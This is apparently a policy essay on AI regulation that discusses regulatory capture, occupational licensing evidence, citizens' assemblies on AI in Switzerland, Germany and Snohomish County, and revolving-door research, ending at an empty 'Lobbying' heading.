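Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a single central regulator for AI, partly because special interests might come to control it. These include not only AI companies but also professions whose work AI threatens, which could turn the regulator against a technology that would serve the public well. Ball instead proposes competing private bodies, under government supervision, that certify developers who choose to join. In return, those developers would get protection from some lawsuits.

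Occupational licensing is a good test of the objection, because American states have long let professions help to regulate themselves. Rebecca Haw Allensworth's *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) examined nearly 1,800 state licensing boards and found that the law gave members of the licensed profession a majority on 85 per cent of them. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger's *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013) found that licensed workers earned about 18 per cent more than comparable workers without a licence, though some of that gap may reflect differences in skill that their survey didn't measure.

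Studies of particular professions address more directly whether the public gains anything for the higher price. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), Kleiner and colleagues studied state rules on what nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) may do without a doctor. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine child health check by 3 to 16 per cent, but the researchers found no improvement in infant mortality. In *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (2008), Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan similarly found that state tests for new teachers raised pay but not quality, as measured by the teachers' educational background.

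Licensing can also save lives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) used the different dates at which American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7 per cent. Midwives' training varied enormously at the time, so a minimum standard had more room to improve care than it would in a modern hospital.

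A North Carolina court case shows how a profession can use regulatory power against competitors. Dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people without a dental licence to stop whitening teeth. Few of the complaints mentioned harm to customers, and most were chiefly about low prices. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by practising dentists was not exempt from competition law unless the state actively supervised it.

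So Ball is right that professions can capture a regulator. The North Carolina case comes close to meeting Carpenter's three-part test, since the dentists acted, the board's policy followed their interest, and the public had little to gain from it. But the dentists held a majority on the board and could issue orders. A nurse with one seat on an advisory council has neither, so the case is better evidence against letting a profession run an AI regulator than against letting it advise one. Ball's private certifiers could also be captured, because they would depend on developers for their business. He anticipates this and proposes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

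It also matters whether a profession is asking for a rule that reserves work for its own members. A ban on selling pupils' data restricts companies without reserving any work for teachers. Illinois's ban on AI therapy does reserve work for therapists, so its supporters should have to show that it protects patients. Some evidence suggests that it could deprive patients of effective help. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either used a therapy chatbot for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Those who used the chatbot improved more. The trial team had developed the chatbot and monitored its conversations, so the result is weak evidence about unsupervised products, but it is a reason to test such tools before banning all of them.

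The AFT's proposal to keep digital tutors out of elementary schools needs the same scrutiny. Young children may learn better from a person, and teachers are well placed to notice if they do, but teachers could also lose their jobs if tutoring software works. A government considering the ban would want to hear from parents and see trial results before relying on the union's judgment.

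## Citizens chosen by lot

Parents' groups and unions speak mainly for their members, and residents who turn up on their own behalf aren't typical either. In *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick matched speakers at planning meetings in Massachusetts with voter records. The speakers tended to be older than other voters and were more likely to be men and homeowners. They also opposed new housing far more often than the general public did.

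Supporters of citizens' assemblies want to hear from people who rarely take part in public consultation, so they invite residents at random and usually pay them. Mackey Guenther, who used to collect residents' views on planning for a city near Seattle, says in KNKX's public radio report *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) that the usual methods miss younger working families.

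Dirk Wedel, a state legislator in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, argues in *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* that only random selection guarantees independent work. But many members of the assembly he was supporting, on AI and care in old age, worked in health care or looked after relatives. Random selection doesn't remove private interests, though it does stop organisations from choosing their own representatives.

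### The two lotteries

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers first wrote to 7,000 people whom the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random, and asked them to fill in a questionnaire and say whether they could attend for four days. Of the 734 who replied, 177 volunteered, which was 2.5 per cent of everyone invited.

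The second lottery picked 40 of the volunteers. A simple draw would have produced too many graduates, so the organisers stratified it. They set targets for traits such as age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to meet them. Graduates made up 49 per cent of the volunteers but 38 per cent of the final group. About 15 of the 87 graduates got a seat, or roughly 17 per cent, compared with about 25 of the other 90 volunteers, or roughly 28 per cent.

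Low take-up is the obvious weakness of this method. Stratification can only partly correct for it, and only on traits that the organisers measure. People on the political right made up 11 per cent of those who answered the Swiss questionnaire, 7 per cent of the volunteers and 8 per cent of the assembly. People who give up two weekends to discuss AI may also be more enthusiastic or more worried about it than most. The Swiss organisers asked people how they felt about AI but set no targets for those attitudes. Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly in 2020, did set targets for concern about climate change, so organisers can reduce this bias.

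Lists of addresses also miss people who don't have one. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, organisers posted 15,000 letters for a 2026 assembly on AI and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. Self-selection is a smaller problem in an assembly chosen by lot than in an open consultation, where all participants volunteer and officials seldom correct for it.

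### From witnesses to a vote

Members spend the first sessions learning about the subject. In Snohomish they heard from professors, company heads and a former prime minister of Norway, then studied a list of the AI tools the county already used. On the second weekend they acted out situations such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an automated emergency operator. They wrote proposals and stuck them on the walls for others to comment on. One group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 per cent of the time, while others preferred a limit of 5 per cent.

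On the last day members voted anonymously by phone, and a recommendation needed 80 per cent to pass. A threshold this high helps the council identify broad agreement, but it can block proposals that most members support. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, failed with 79 per cent. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes and needed 24. The organisers had chosen 40 people, of whom 32 came on the first day, so a few absences may have decided the result.

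After the vote, the government should reply. Snohomish's council had agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the recommendations, according to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for such assemblies. In its editorial *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), the local newspaper The Herald expected the council to explain which proposals it would carry out and why.

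### What three assemblies recommended

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council. The table compares three later assemblies.

| | French-speaking Switzerland | North Rhine-Westphalia | Snohomish County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 2025 | April–June 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Organiser | EPFL's AI centre, with the University of Geneva | State parliament | Civic Genius, a non-profit, with the council's support |
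| People invited | 7,000 | 5,000 | About 15,000 |
| Members | 40 | 78 | 29 at the end |
| Length | 4 days | 8 days | 3 weekends, about 40 hours |
| Subject | AI in general | AI and digital services in old age | The county's own use of AI |

The Swiss assembly wanted a federal office for AI, lasting public funding for AI research, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. No government had commissioned the assembly, so none had to respond.

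The German assembly recommended a chatbot to answer questions about care and submit applications for people, as Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* reports. It wanted local staff such as neighbourhood nurses to work alongside the chatbot, and supported widespread use of robots in nursing homes to relieve staff. The members presented their report on 23 June, and the state parliament planned to debate it before sending it to a committee.

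The Snohomish assembly passed 35 recommendations. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions and staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails. They also wanted an employee to check any algorithmic result that harms a resident and offer an appeal, and they proposed an oversight board of experts, residents and county employees. The county council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Jared Mead, a council member, said that the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*). New America's announcement of an event that November, *Assembling in the Age of AI*, mentions the 35 recommendations but no decision on any of them.

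Each Snohomish member received $500, or $14,500 in total for the 29 who finished. Postage, facilitators and rooms probably cost more than that, and five foundations helped to pay. National assemblies are much more expensive. Climate Assembly UK had 108 members and cost about £520,000.

### Who sets the question, picks the witnesses and pays

Jessica Rhodes, a member of the Snohomish assembly, complained that facilitators cut short discussion of the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, who runs Civic Genius, replied that the assembly had to answer a specific question on which the council wanted guidance. That is a reasonable defence, but counties in Washington control building outside city limits, so the council had some power over data centres. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add them as an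 appendix.

Members in North Rhine-Westphalia were asked how digital progress and AI can support a self-determined life in old age. The question assumes that they can, which made members more likely to propose a chatbot than a ban. The Swiss members chose their own issues, but as a result some of their proposals were too vague for a minister to act on easily, such as a request to "adapt and strengthen copyright protection".

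Witnesses may influence members more than the discussion does. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that members of an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest changed their minds mostly while gathering information, and less during the formal discussion that followed. The jury had only 12 members, but the result is a good reason to ask who chooses the witnesses.

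In Switzerland the main expert was Marcel Salathé of EPFL's AI centre, which had organised the assembly and co-funded it with a foundation. The members proposed lasting research funding and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. Salathé may not have influenced the proposal, since 57 per cent of respondents to the earlier questionnaire already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. However, they could judge only the witnesses they heard, and a hospital director, for example, might have told them about other uses for the money.

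One of the Snohomish witnesses was Al Hleileh, head of Civic Marketplace, a company that runs a purchasing platform for local governments and sponsored Barrett and Greene's favourable article about the assembly. The county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence, so no county employees gave evidence, even though they would have to follow the new rules. Still, there is little sign that industry got its way. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

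Companies have more influence when they help to run the exercise. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has organised forums with Meta since December 2022, at first on bullying in virtual reality and from 2023 on AI. In these deliberative polls, participants hear experts and discuss a subject, then answer a questionnaire rather than agree on recommendations. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in one on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal collaborated on it. The lab's *People Shaping AI* says that academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance.

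That check doesn't cover the choice of questions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives two: how people should use agents, and where users see the most value in them. Neither covers who should pay when an agent makes an expensive mistake. Participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks and became more open to medical and financial ones if the user had to approve the final step. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underlined the importance of the company's existing work, and Meta doesn't name any product it changed. A forum like this is a sensible way for companies to learn what customers want, but governments shouldn't treat it as evidence of what regulation the public wants.

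In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. But as the Swiss case shows, when an assembly is independent of governments, nobody has a duty to answer it.

### How opinions change

After four days, the Swiss members reported a more favourable view of AI, and the change was statistically significant. In the Snohomish assembly, Hillary Moralez had hoped to stop the county from using AI at all but came to see its value for services such as translation. Another member, Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had come to help the county get the most out of AI, began to think more about its social effects.

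The Swiss result comes from an exit survey of 39 participants with no comparison group, so the news could have caused part of the change. To address this problem, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab usually also surveys people who don't deliberate. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the lab compared 254 participants with 340 others for an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law.

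With such controls, the lab has measured large changes of opinion on other subjects. In 2019 it brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. The share of Republican participants who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from about 80 per cent to about 40 per cent. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports significant changes of opinion in the first forum on AI chatbots, and the views of people who used chatbots and people who didn't moved closer together.

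A change in the average doesn't show how individual opinions changed. If everyone becomes slightly more favourable to AI, the average rises, but the same people remain the most sceptical. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) therefore use a statistic called Kendall's tau to measure whether participants change places. For each pair of participants, they check whether the one who was more favourable before the discussion is still more favourable afterwards. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. Four people form six pairs, so if one pair reverses, tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means that nobody changed places, although everyone's opinion may have changed.

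### People who weren't there

Most residents never attend an assembly, so its effect on public trust depends on what non-participants think of it. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this with 3,102 people in Belgium for *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023). Participants read about a decision that politicians had made either alone or after consulting an assembly. Compared with politicians deciding alone, consulting an assembly raised political support if the government adopted all its recommendations and lowered support if it adopted none.

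This makes ignored recommendations a more serious problem than low take-up. France's citizens' convention on the climate made 149 proposals in 2020, after President Macron promised to pass them on "without filter". The government dropped or weakened many of them, and in 2021 the convention's members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Snohomish's council made a safer promise by agreeing to respond to recommendations but not to adopt them. No experiment has shown whether explaining a refusal well avoids the loss of support, but an explanation at least lets residents judge the council's reasons.

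Everyone in an experiment reads about the assembly, but in real life many people have never heard of it. Before British Columbia's 2005 referendum on a voting system proposed by a citizens' assembly, a large share of voters knew nothing about the assembly. Those who knew about it were more likely to vote for its proposal. An assembly of 29 people will do little to increase trust in a county of more than 870,000 unless the council and the local press tell residents about it.

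Voters can't remove assembly members who give bad advice, but they can't remove appointed experts either, and in both cases elected politicians still make the decision. The public seems to prefer this arrangement. In *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?* (2023), Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger asked Germans to compare hypothetical citizens' forums and found that they preferred advisory forums to ones with the power to decide.

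In Ireland, voters must approve any assembly proposal that requires a change to the constitution. In 2018, 66 per cent voted to lift the constitutional ban on abortion, as an assembly had recommended. In March 2024, voters rejected two amendments on the family and care by large majorities. Another assembly had called for changes in both areas, but the government wrote its own wording. Some supporters of the assembly's proposals thought the government's clause on care was too weak.

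## How an industry can come to steer its own regulation

Few people will give up three weekends for a policy that affects them only slightly, so Snohomish County paid each member of its assembly $500. A company whose profits depend on a policy will pay its own people to attend. The economist Mancur Olson based *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) on this difference, and Dickinson cites it alongside Stigler to explain why technology rules tend to favour large firms.

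### A rule worth $12 to everyone

Suppose a government proposes a safety rule for AI models. It would cost six developers $100 million each, or $600 million in all, and save 100 million people $12 each, perhaps by preventing fraud. The total benefit of $1.2 billion is twice the cost.

A lobbying campaign that cuts the rule's chances by ten percentage points saves each developer an expected $10 million, so each has reason to spend several million dollars on it. A citizen has almost no reason to act, because even a letter that raised the rule's chances by a full percentage point would be worth only 12 cents to its writer. The same letter would be worth nearly $12 million to everyone else combined.

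If each citizen gave a dollar, they would raise $100 million, enough for a very large campaign. But citizens get the $12 whether or not they gave, so each does best by leaving it to the others. The six developers face the same temptation, because a campaign by one helps the other five, but they can agree in one meeting to split the bill, and they will notice if one doesn't pay. Olson expected large groups to organise mainly where membership is compulsory or brings something that outsiders don't get, such as a union's legal help.

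Stigler argued that firms often want regulation. A government can subsidise an industry, keep newcomers out, hold back substitutes or fix prices, and the industry can offer politicians votes and money in return. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks were a greater threat to railways.

Suppose, using the same numbers, that a licensing requirement shuts out cheaper rivals, so that the six developers gain $100 million each and 100 million customers each pay $12 more. Together the customers lose twice what the developers gain, but each loses too little to have much reason to object. Olson's logic therefore predicts that large firms will win whether they want less regulation or more, but it doesn't predict which they will want.

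It also predicts less public action than there has been. The US Congress passed strict laws on car safety in 1966 and clean air in 1970, although the industries had far more at stake per head than the public did. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson attributed such laws to campaigners and politicians who make a name for themselves by taking up a widely shared grievance. AI offers them an opening, since 57 per cent of Americans in a Pew poll rated its risks to society as high and only 25 per cent rated its benefits that way, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government. Some people also stand to lose more than $12. The animation artists who wrote to US agencies believed that AI threatened their livelihoods, which is reason enough to organise.

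### Influence through information, outlook and jobs

An industry can also influence officials who have never taken its money. An agency that wants to require a safety test needs to know what the test costs and what it would catch, and the developer usually knows more about both. The developer can sway the agency without lying, by giving the price of the most thorough version and not mentioning a cheaper one that works nearly as well. Ball points out that such capture can grow out of routine contact, since officials find it hard not to defer to people who understand the technology better. Officials also want the information. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

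Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that governments have a "technical deficit" because they struggle to turn laws into technical requirements. They also argue that letting industry write the requirements creates a "democratic deficit". How much risk to accept in return for efficiency is a question of values, and voters can't remove an engineer who answers it badly. They propose that governments set the outcomes and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. This oversight would be compulsory, whereas Ball's certification would be voluntary, but in both schemes companies would pay the bodies that oversee them.

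Officials can also have too much information, as Wendy Wagner, a law professor, explained in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). US courts may refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period, so a company that might sue has good reason to raise every possible objection in detail, and it faces no penalty for length. The agency's staff spend their time answering, and groups with one or two experts can't keep up and drop out. By the end, the company may be the only outsider still arguing about the details.

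Wagner's mechanism can work even when the material is accurate and balanced. It also doesn't require citations, so the low citation rate that Tran and colleagues found in business comments doesn't rule it out.

Officials' backgrounds can give an industry a third route to influence. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, used the term "cultural capture" to help explain why American financial regulators trusted banks so much before the 2008 crisis. He argued that officials are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An official who went to university with an AI developer's policy chief and admires the company's work may accept an argument from the policy chief that they would have rejected from a stranger.

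Cultural capture is difficult to prove because an argument that an official hears from a friend in industry may also be right. One sign would be an official rejecting a proposal from a consumer group and later accepting the same proposal from a company. Without such a comparison, critics can attribute any agreement between officials and industry to cultural capture, and nobody can show they are wrong.

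The hope of a later job with a developer affects an official's interests more directly, because it gives the official a reason not to annoy the company. But it can also encourage stricter regulation, since a company may pay most for the person who wrote the strictest and most complicated rules and knows how to comply with them. Former officials can also influence policy through the people they still know in government. A waiting period before they may lobby former colleagues limits this influence, but it does less to change the incentives of officials still in government, who can look forward to a job that starts with other duties.

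### Seventeen interviews

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to find out which of these routes AI companies use. Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI.

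Wei showed the interviewees a list of channels through which industry can influence policy, asked them to add any that were missing, and then asked which mattered most in AI. Two co-authors separately sorted the answers by channel. The table shows in how many interviews each channel came up as important.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
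| Advocacy | Lobby, testify and meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for their expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns, politicians or their staff | 4 |
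| Information overload | Send officials more than they can process | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay a decision by using its procedures | 1 |

Five other channels, including the revolving door and personal relationships, each came up in three to six interviews.

The examples explain the high count for agenda-setting. Interviewees said that companies argue that regulation would mean losing a race with China, publish voluntary safety policies that then become the starting point for law, and move the discussion into technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared debating companies on technical detail to arguing with the military about its own statistics, since the military has more of them and can always produce new ones. An example of information management was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

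Some of the experts said the revolving door between government and industry wasn't yet a major problem, while others expected it to become one when governments had rules to enforce. One recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The aide's connection to Schumer may have helped, but Microsoft is one of the largest companies in the field and might have had two people there anyway.

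The counts measure how many interviewees named a channel, not how much it changed policy. Seeing a list may have led interviewees to name channels they would not otherwise have mentioned. Researchers see industry money in universities firsthand, which may have raised the count for academic capture, and think tanks compete with companies for officials' attention. Overload may have had a low count because Wagner's mechanism works on agencies that are writing binding rules, and in early 2024 the American debate was mostly about what Congress should do.

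Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their study that American AI policy was already captured. Their sample was not random, and the study covers only the United States. Most interviewees did not believe that capture had already happened, though many were worried about industry influence. A list of channels is evidence for industry action, the third part of Carpenter's test, but does not settle the other two parts.

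In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) instead studied 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 patterns of corporate capture. Other researchers can check these articles, unlike anonymous interviews. But reporters mostly write about what they can see, so the method probably misses much of what the interviewees described, such as private dinners. Each instance is an attempt at influence or a sign of it, and a single one would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

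### Safety research as an argument against rules

Some of the agenda-setting concerns safety itself. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use protective technologies both to avoid laws and to change them. They borrow this distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who drew it in 2003 when writing about music-sharing software.

Encryption is an example of avoidance. If a company encrypts its users' messages so that it can't read them, it protects their privacy, but it also has nothing readable to give a court or an investigator. In a related argument, Google said that privacy-enhancing technologies would make it difficult to show compliance with the dataset requirements in the EU's draft AI Act.

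Developers run tests, known as evaluations, to see what a model can do. They have promised to add safeguards when an evaluation shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and they describe the evaluations as rigorous to make that promise credible. When a legislature proposes binding rules, the same companies call the science "nascent". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024, about California's bill SB 1047, that this "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge describe a loop in which evaluations are treated as good enough to justify self-regulation but never good enough for law, and as always needing more research, some of which the companies pay for.

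Both statements can be true, because a test may be good enough for a company to use in deciding when to be careful but too unreliable for a court to base a fine on. Yew and Judge's argument is about what officials overlook when they consider only the protection the technologies offer, and they don't claim that the technologies fail to protect anyone. One way to judge a company's sincerity is to look at what it does when a legislature removes the features it objected to. Anthropic told California's governor in August 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it supported a narrower successor that became law. At least in Anthropic's case, that is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep all rules voluntary. A company that finds a new objection to each draft deserves more suspicion.

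### Is AI especially easy to capture?

In a 2025 article that Dickinson cites, Metcalf gives three reasons to expect capture in AI. The technology changes quickly, so a regulator has to keep asking developers what its rules now apply to. Developers also know far more about their models than anyone else does. Finally, money and computing power are concentrated in a few firms, which makes it easier for them to organise, as in the example of the six developers.

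All three are true of AI, but they indicate how easily an industry could capture its regulator, not whether it has. Concentration also has an advantage for the public. Ball notes that because only a few firms build the most capable models, the government can keep track of them without greatly expanding its abilities. Rapid change may also undermine a captured rule, since a requirement written to suit this year's leading models may better suit a rival's models in two years.

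Ball doubts that the leading firms would seek such protection. He writes that in recent decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats", meaning rules that keep rivals out. He says large firms have more often used existing rules to their advantage, and cites Lina Khan's study of how Amazon grew within American competition law. But one company's history is weak support for a claim about a whole industry, and Ball does not count what firms have lobbied for.

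Ball's claim has possible counterexamples. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable AI models, although he wanted to spare smaller companies. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* treats a Washington State bill on facial recognition as an apparent case of capture. In 2018 Microsoft had published a list of what such a law should contain, including independent testing and human review of important decisions, and it then took part in the state's deliberations. But it did so partly to rule out a ban, and Amazon was trying to ease the restrictions. Both companies seem to have worried more about losing customers than about new rivals, so the case is only weak evidence against Ball's claim.

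### Too weak, or too hard for small firms

Some people who warn of capture in AI fear that companies will get rules too weak to protect anyone, while others fear rules so demanding that only the largest companies can comply. Most of the experts Wei interviewed had the first fear. Only three discussed the use of rules to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses and so had little to defend, which is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. That argument is better, but it doesn't cover small companies that adapt an existing model.

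*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a badly designed legal minimum for safety can reduce overall safety. The model has two companies, one that develops a general AI model and one that adapts it for a particular use. The developer may invest less in safety because it can rely on the other company to meet the legal requirement. The result is about incentives and doesn't draw on data from real companies, but one of Wei's interviewees feared that developers would seek this kind of rule, with the duties falling on the businesses that use their models.

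Rules that exclude rivals usually do so through fixed costs. If a law requires an audit that costs $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on the audit, and a start-up with $20 million spends half. Large firms may benefit from such a rule without having asked for it. The R Street Institute applies to AI an old theory about American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the bans increased their own sales. In the institute's version, AI safety campaigners are the Baptists. If large developers merely profit from a rule that the campaigners won, the result may be bad policy, but it does not meet the part of Carpenter's test that requires the industry to have acted.

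Large firms do well both when a rule is weak and when it shuts out small rivals, so we can't tell from their profits and share prices which has happened. It is clearer from small rivals' costs, because a weak rule adds little to them, whereas a rule that shuts small rivals out raises their costs much more, in proportion to their size, than those of the leaders. Small rivals' complaints are less reliable than their costs, since Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors that accuse others of capture.

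What a firm requests during drafting gives an earlier sign of its aims. A large firm that wants weak rules asks for its own duties to be cut, while one that wants to shut out competitors accepts those duties and opposes exemptions for smaller companies. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it did not affect most small developers. If the leading firms had wanted to shut out competitors, they might have supported the bill and asked for a lower threshold. Instead, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might", and the governor vetoed it. Google and Microsoft likewise asked for fewer duties for themselves under the EU's code of practice. So far, the evidence fits the fear that large firms want weak rules better than the fear that they want to shut out competitors.

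That could change as companies' own practices become the model for law. A former congressional staffer told Wei that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, which costs it nothing extra and forces competitors to match it. The White House accord gives its six signatories that opportunity, since they will have paid for the auditors and board committees before any law requires them. If Congress turns the accord's steps into law, the exemption for small developers will be worth watching, both for its size limit and for whether any of the six asks to remove it.

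## Measured evidence of capture in technology and AI

Researchers can rarely check all three parts of Carpenter's test for capture, especially in AI policy. The US patent office is an exception because its staff make hundreds of thousands of similar decisions about named firms, and public records show where many of those staff later work.

### Officials who leave for industry

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all of these employers are law firms that file applications for inventors. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so an examiner can't pick out the easy ones from a favoured firm.

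The study's strictest comparison is between each patent examiner's decisions on applications from their future employer and the same examiner's decisions on applications from other firms, adjusted for how often each firm wins patents in general. Examiners granted their future employer about 8.5 more patents per 100 applications, an increase of 12.6 per cent.

Three other results don't fit well with the explanation that examiners come to admire firms that file good applications and then go to work there. Examiners were also lenient toward firms in the same postcode as their future employer, where they may have been looking for work. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring and smaller in recessions. Patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations than others, which suggests that some did not deserve a grant.

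This is good evidence that the prospect of a job changes official decisions, but examiners work in unusual conditions, deciding alone under supervisors who mostly approve their decisions. Officials who test AI models work on a handful of products that politicians and reporters follow closely, which should make favours harder to hide. The temptation may be greater, though, since AI developers can probably offer a much larger pay rise than a law firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't infer explicit deals from their results. They also warn that a waiting period before such jobs could deter talented people from joining the office.

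Studies of other agencies differ on the direction of the effect. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies of bank examiners that found no sign of capture, and one that found law firms defending companies against the US securities regulator preferred to hire its harsher prosecutors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise finds that whether the revolving door does good or harm depends on the agency. In *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) criticize the debate for treating all revolving-door moves as one practice. They note that supporters claim former regulators help firms comply with the rules.

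The results are less favourable when the government is a customer. ProMarket's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025) reports that contracts awarded after a firm appointed a former regulator were more than twice as likely to be renegotiated at a higher price. The pattern appeared mainly in simpler contracts, so complexity doesn't explain it. AI companies now sell to the same government that may regulate them, and a former official can help them with both sales and regulation.

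### What a lobbyist's connections are worth

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found that when a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24 per cent. In *The Power of K Street*, an article on an earlier version of the study, the three researchers put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. Former officials who become lobbyists usually say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy and procedure, but these lobbyists knew as much as before and had lost a contact in power.

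So clients pay a good deal for access, but the study doesn't measure whether they get different laws in return. The remaining 76 per cent of revenue suggests that the lobbyists are partly right about their expertise, although some of that money may come from other contacts still in office.

### Moves between government and AI companies

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 98 former senior Biden administration officials who had joined the AI industry by 3 August 2026. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. OpenAI's recruits include Benjamin Schwartz, who led the national security division of the office that subsidised American chip factories, and Katrina Mulligan, a former defence official who now heads the company's national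 security partnerships with the government.

The Revolving Door Project campaigns against such moves and defines the industry broadly, including chip makers, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms. It doesn't say how many senior officials went to other industries, so the list can't show whether AI companies hire more of them than banks or law firms do. Some of the 98 may not have planned to leave, since the group acknowledges that the Trump administration pushed out officials who might have stayed.

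The list covers only one party and one direction of movement between government and industry. Members of Congress move too. *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists*, by Fang, describes how former senator Kyrsten Sinema advertised her new job at the law and lobbying firm Hogan Lovells and singled out AI companies as clients. In the other direction, Kupor and Sacks went from venture capital to the White House's AI work. Nobody has yet compared any of these people's decisions about a future or former employer with their decisions about its rivals, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners.

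### Lobbying

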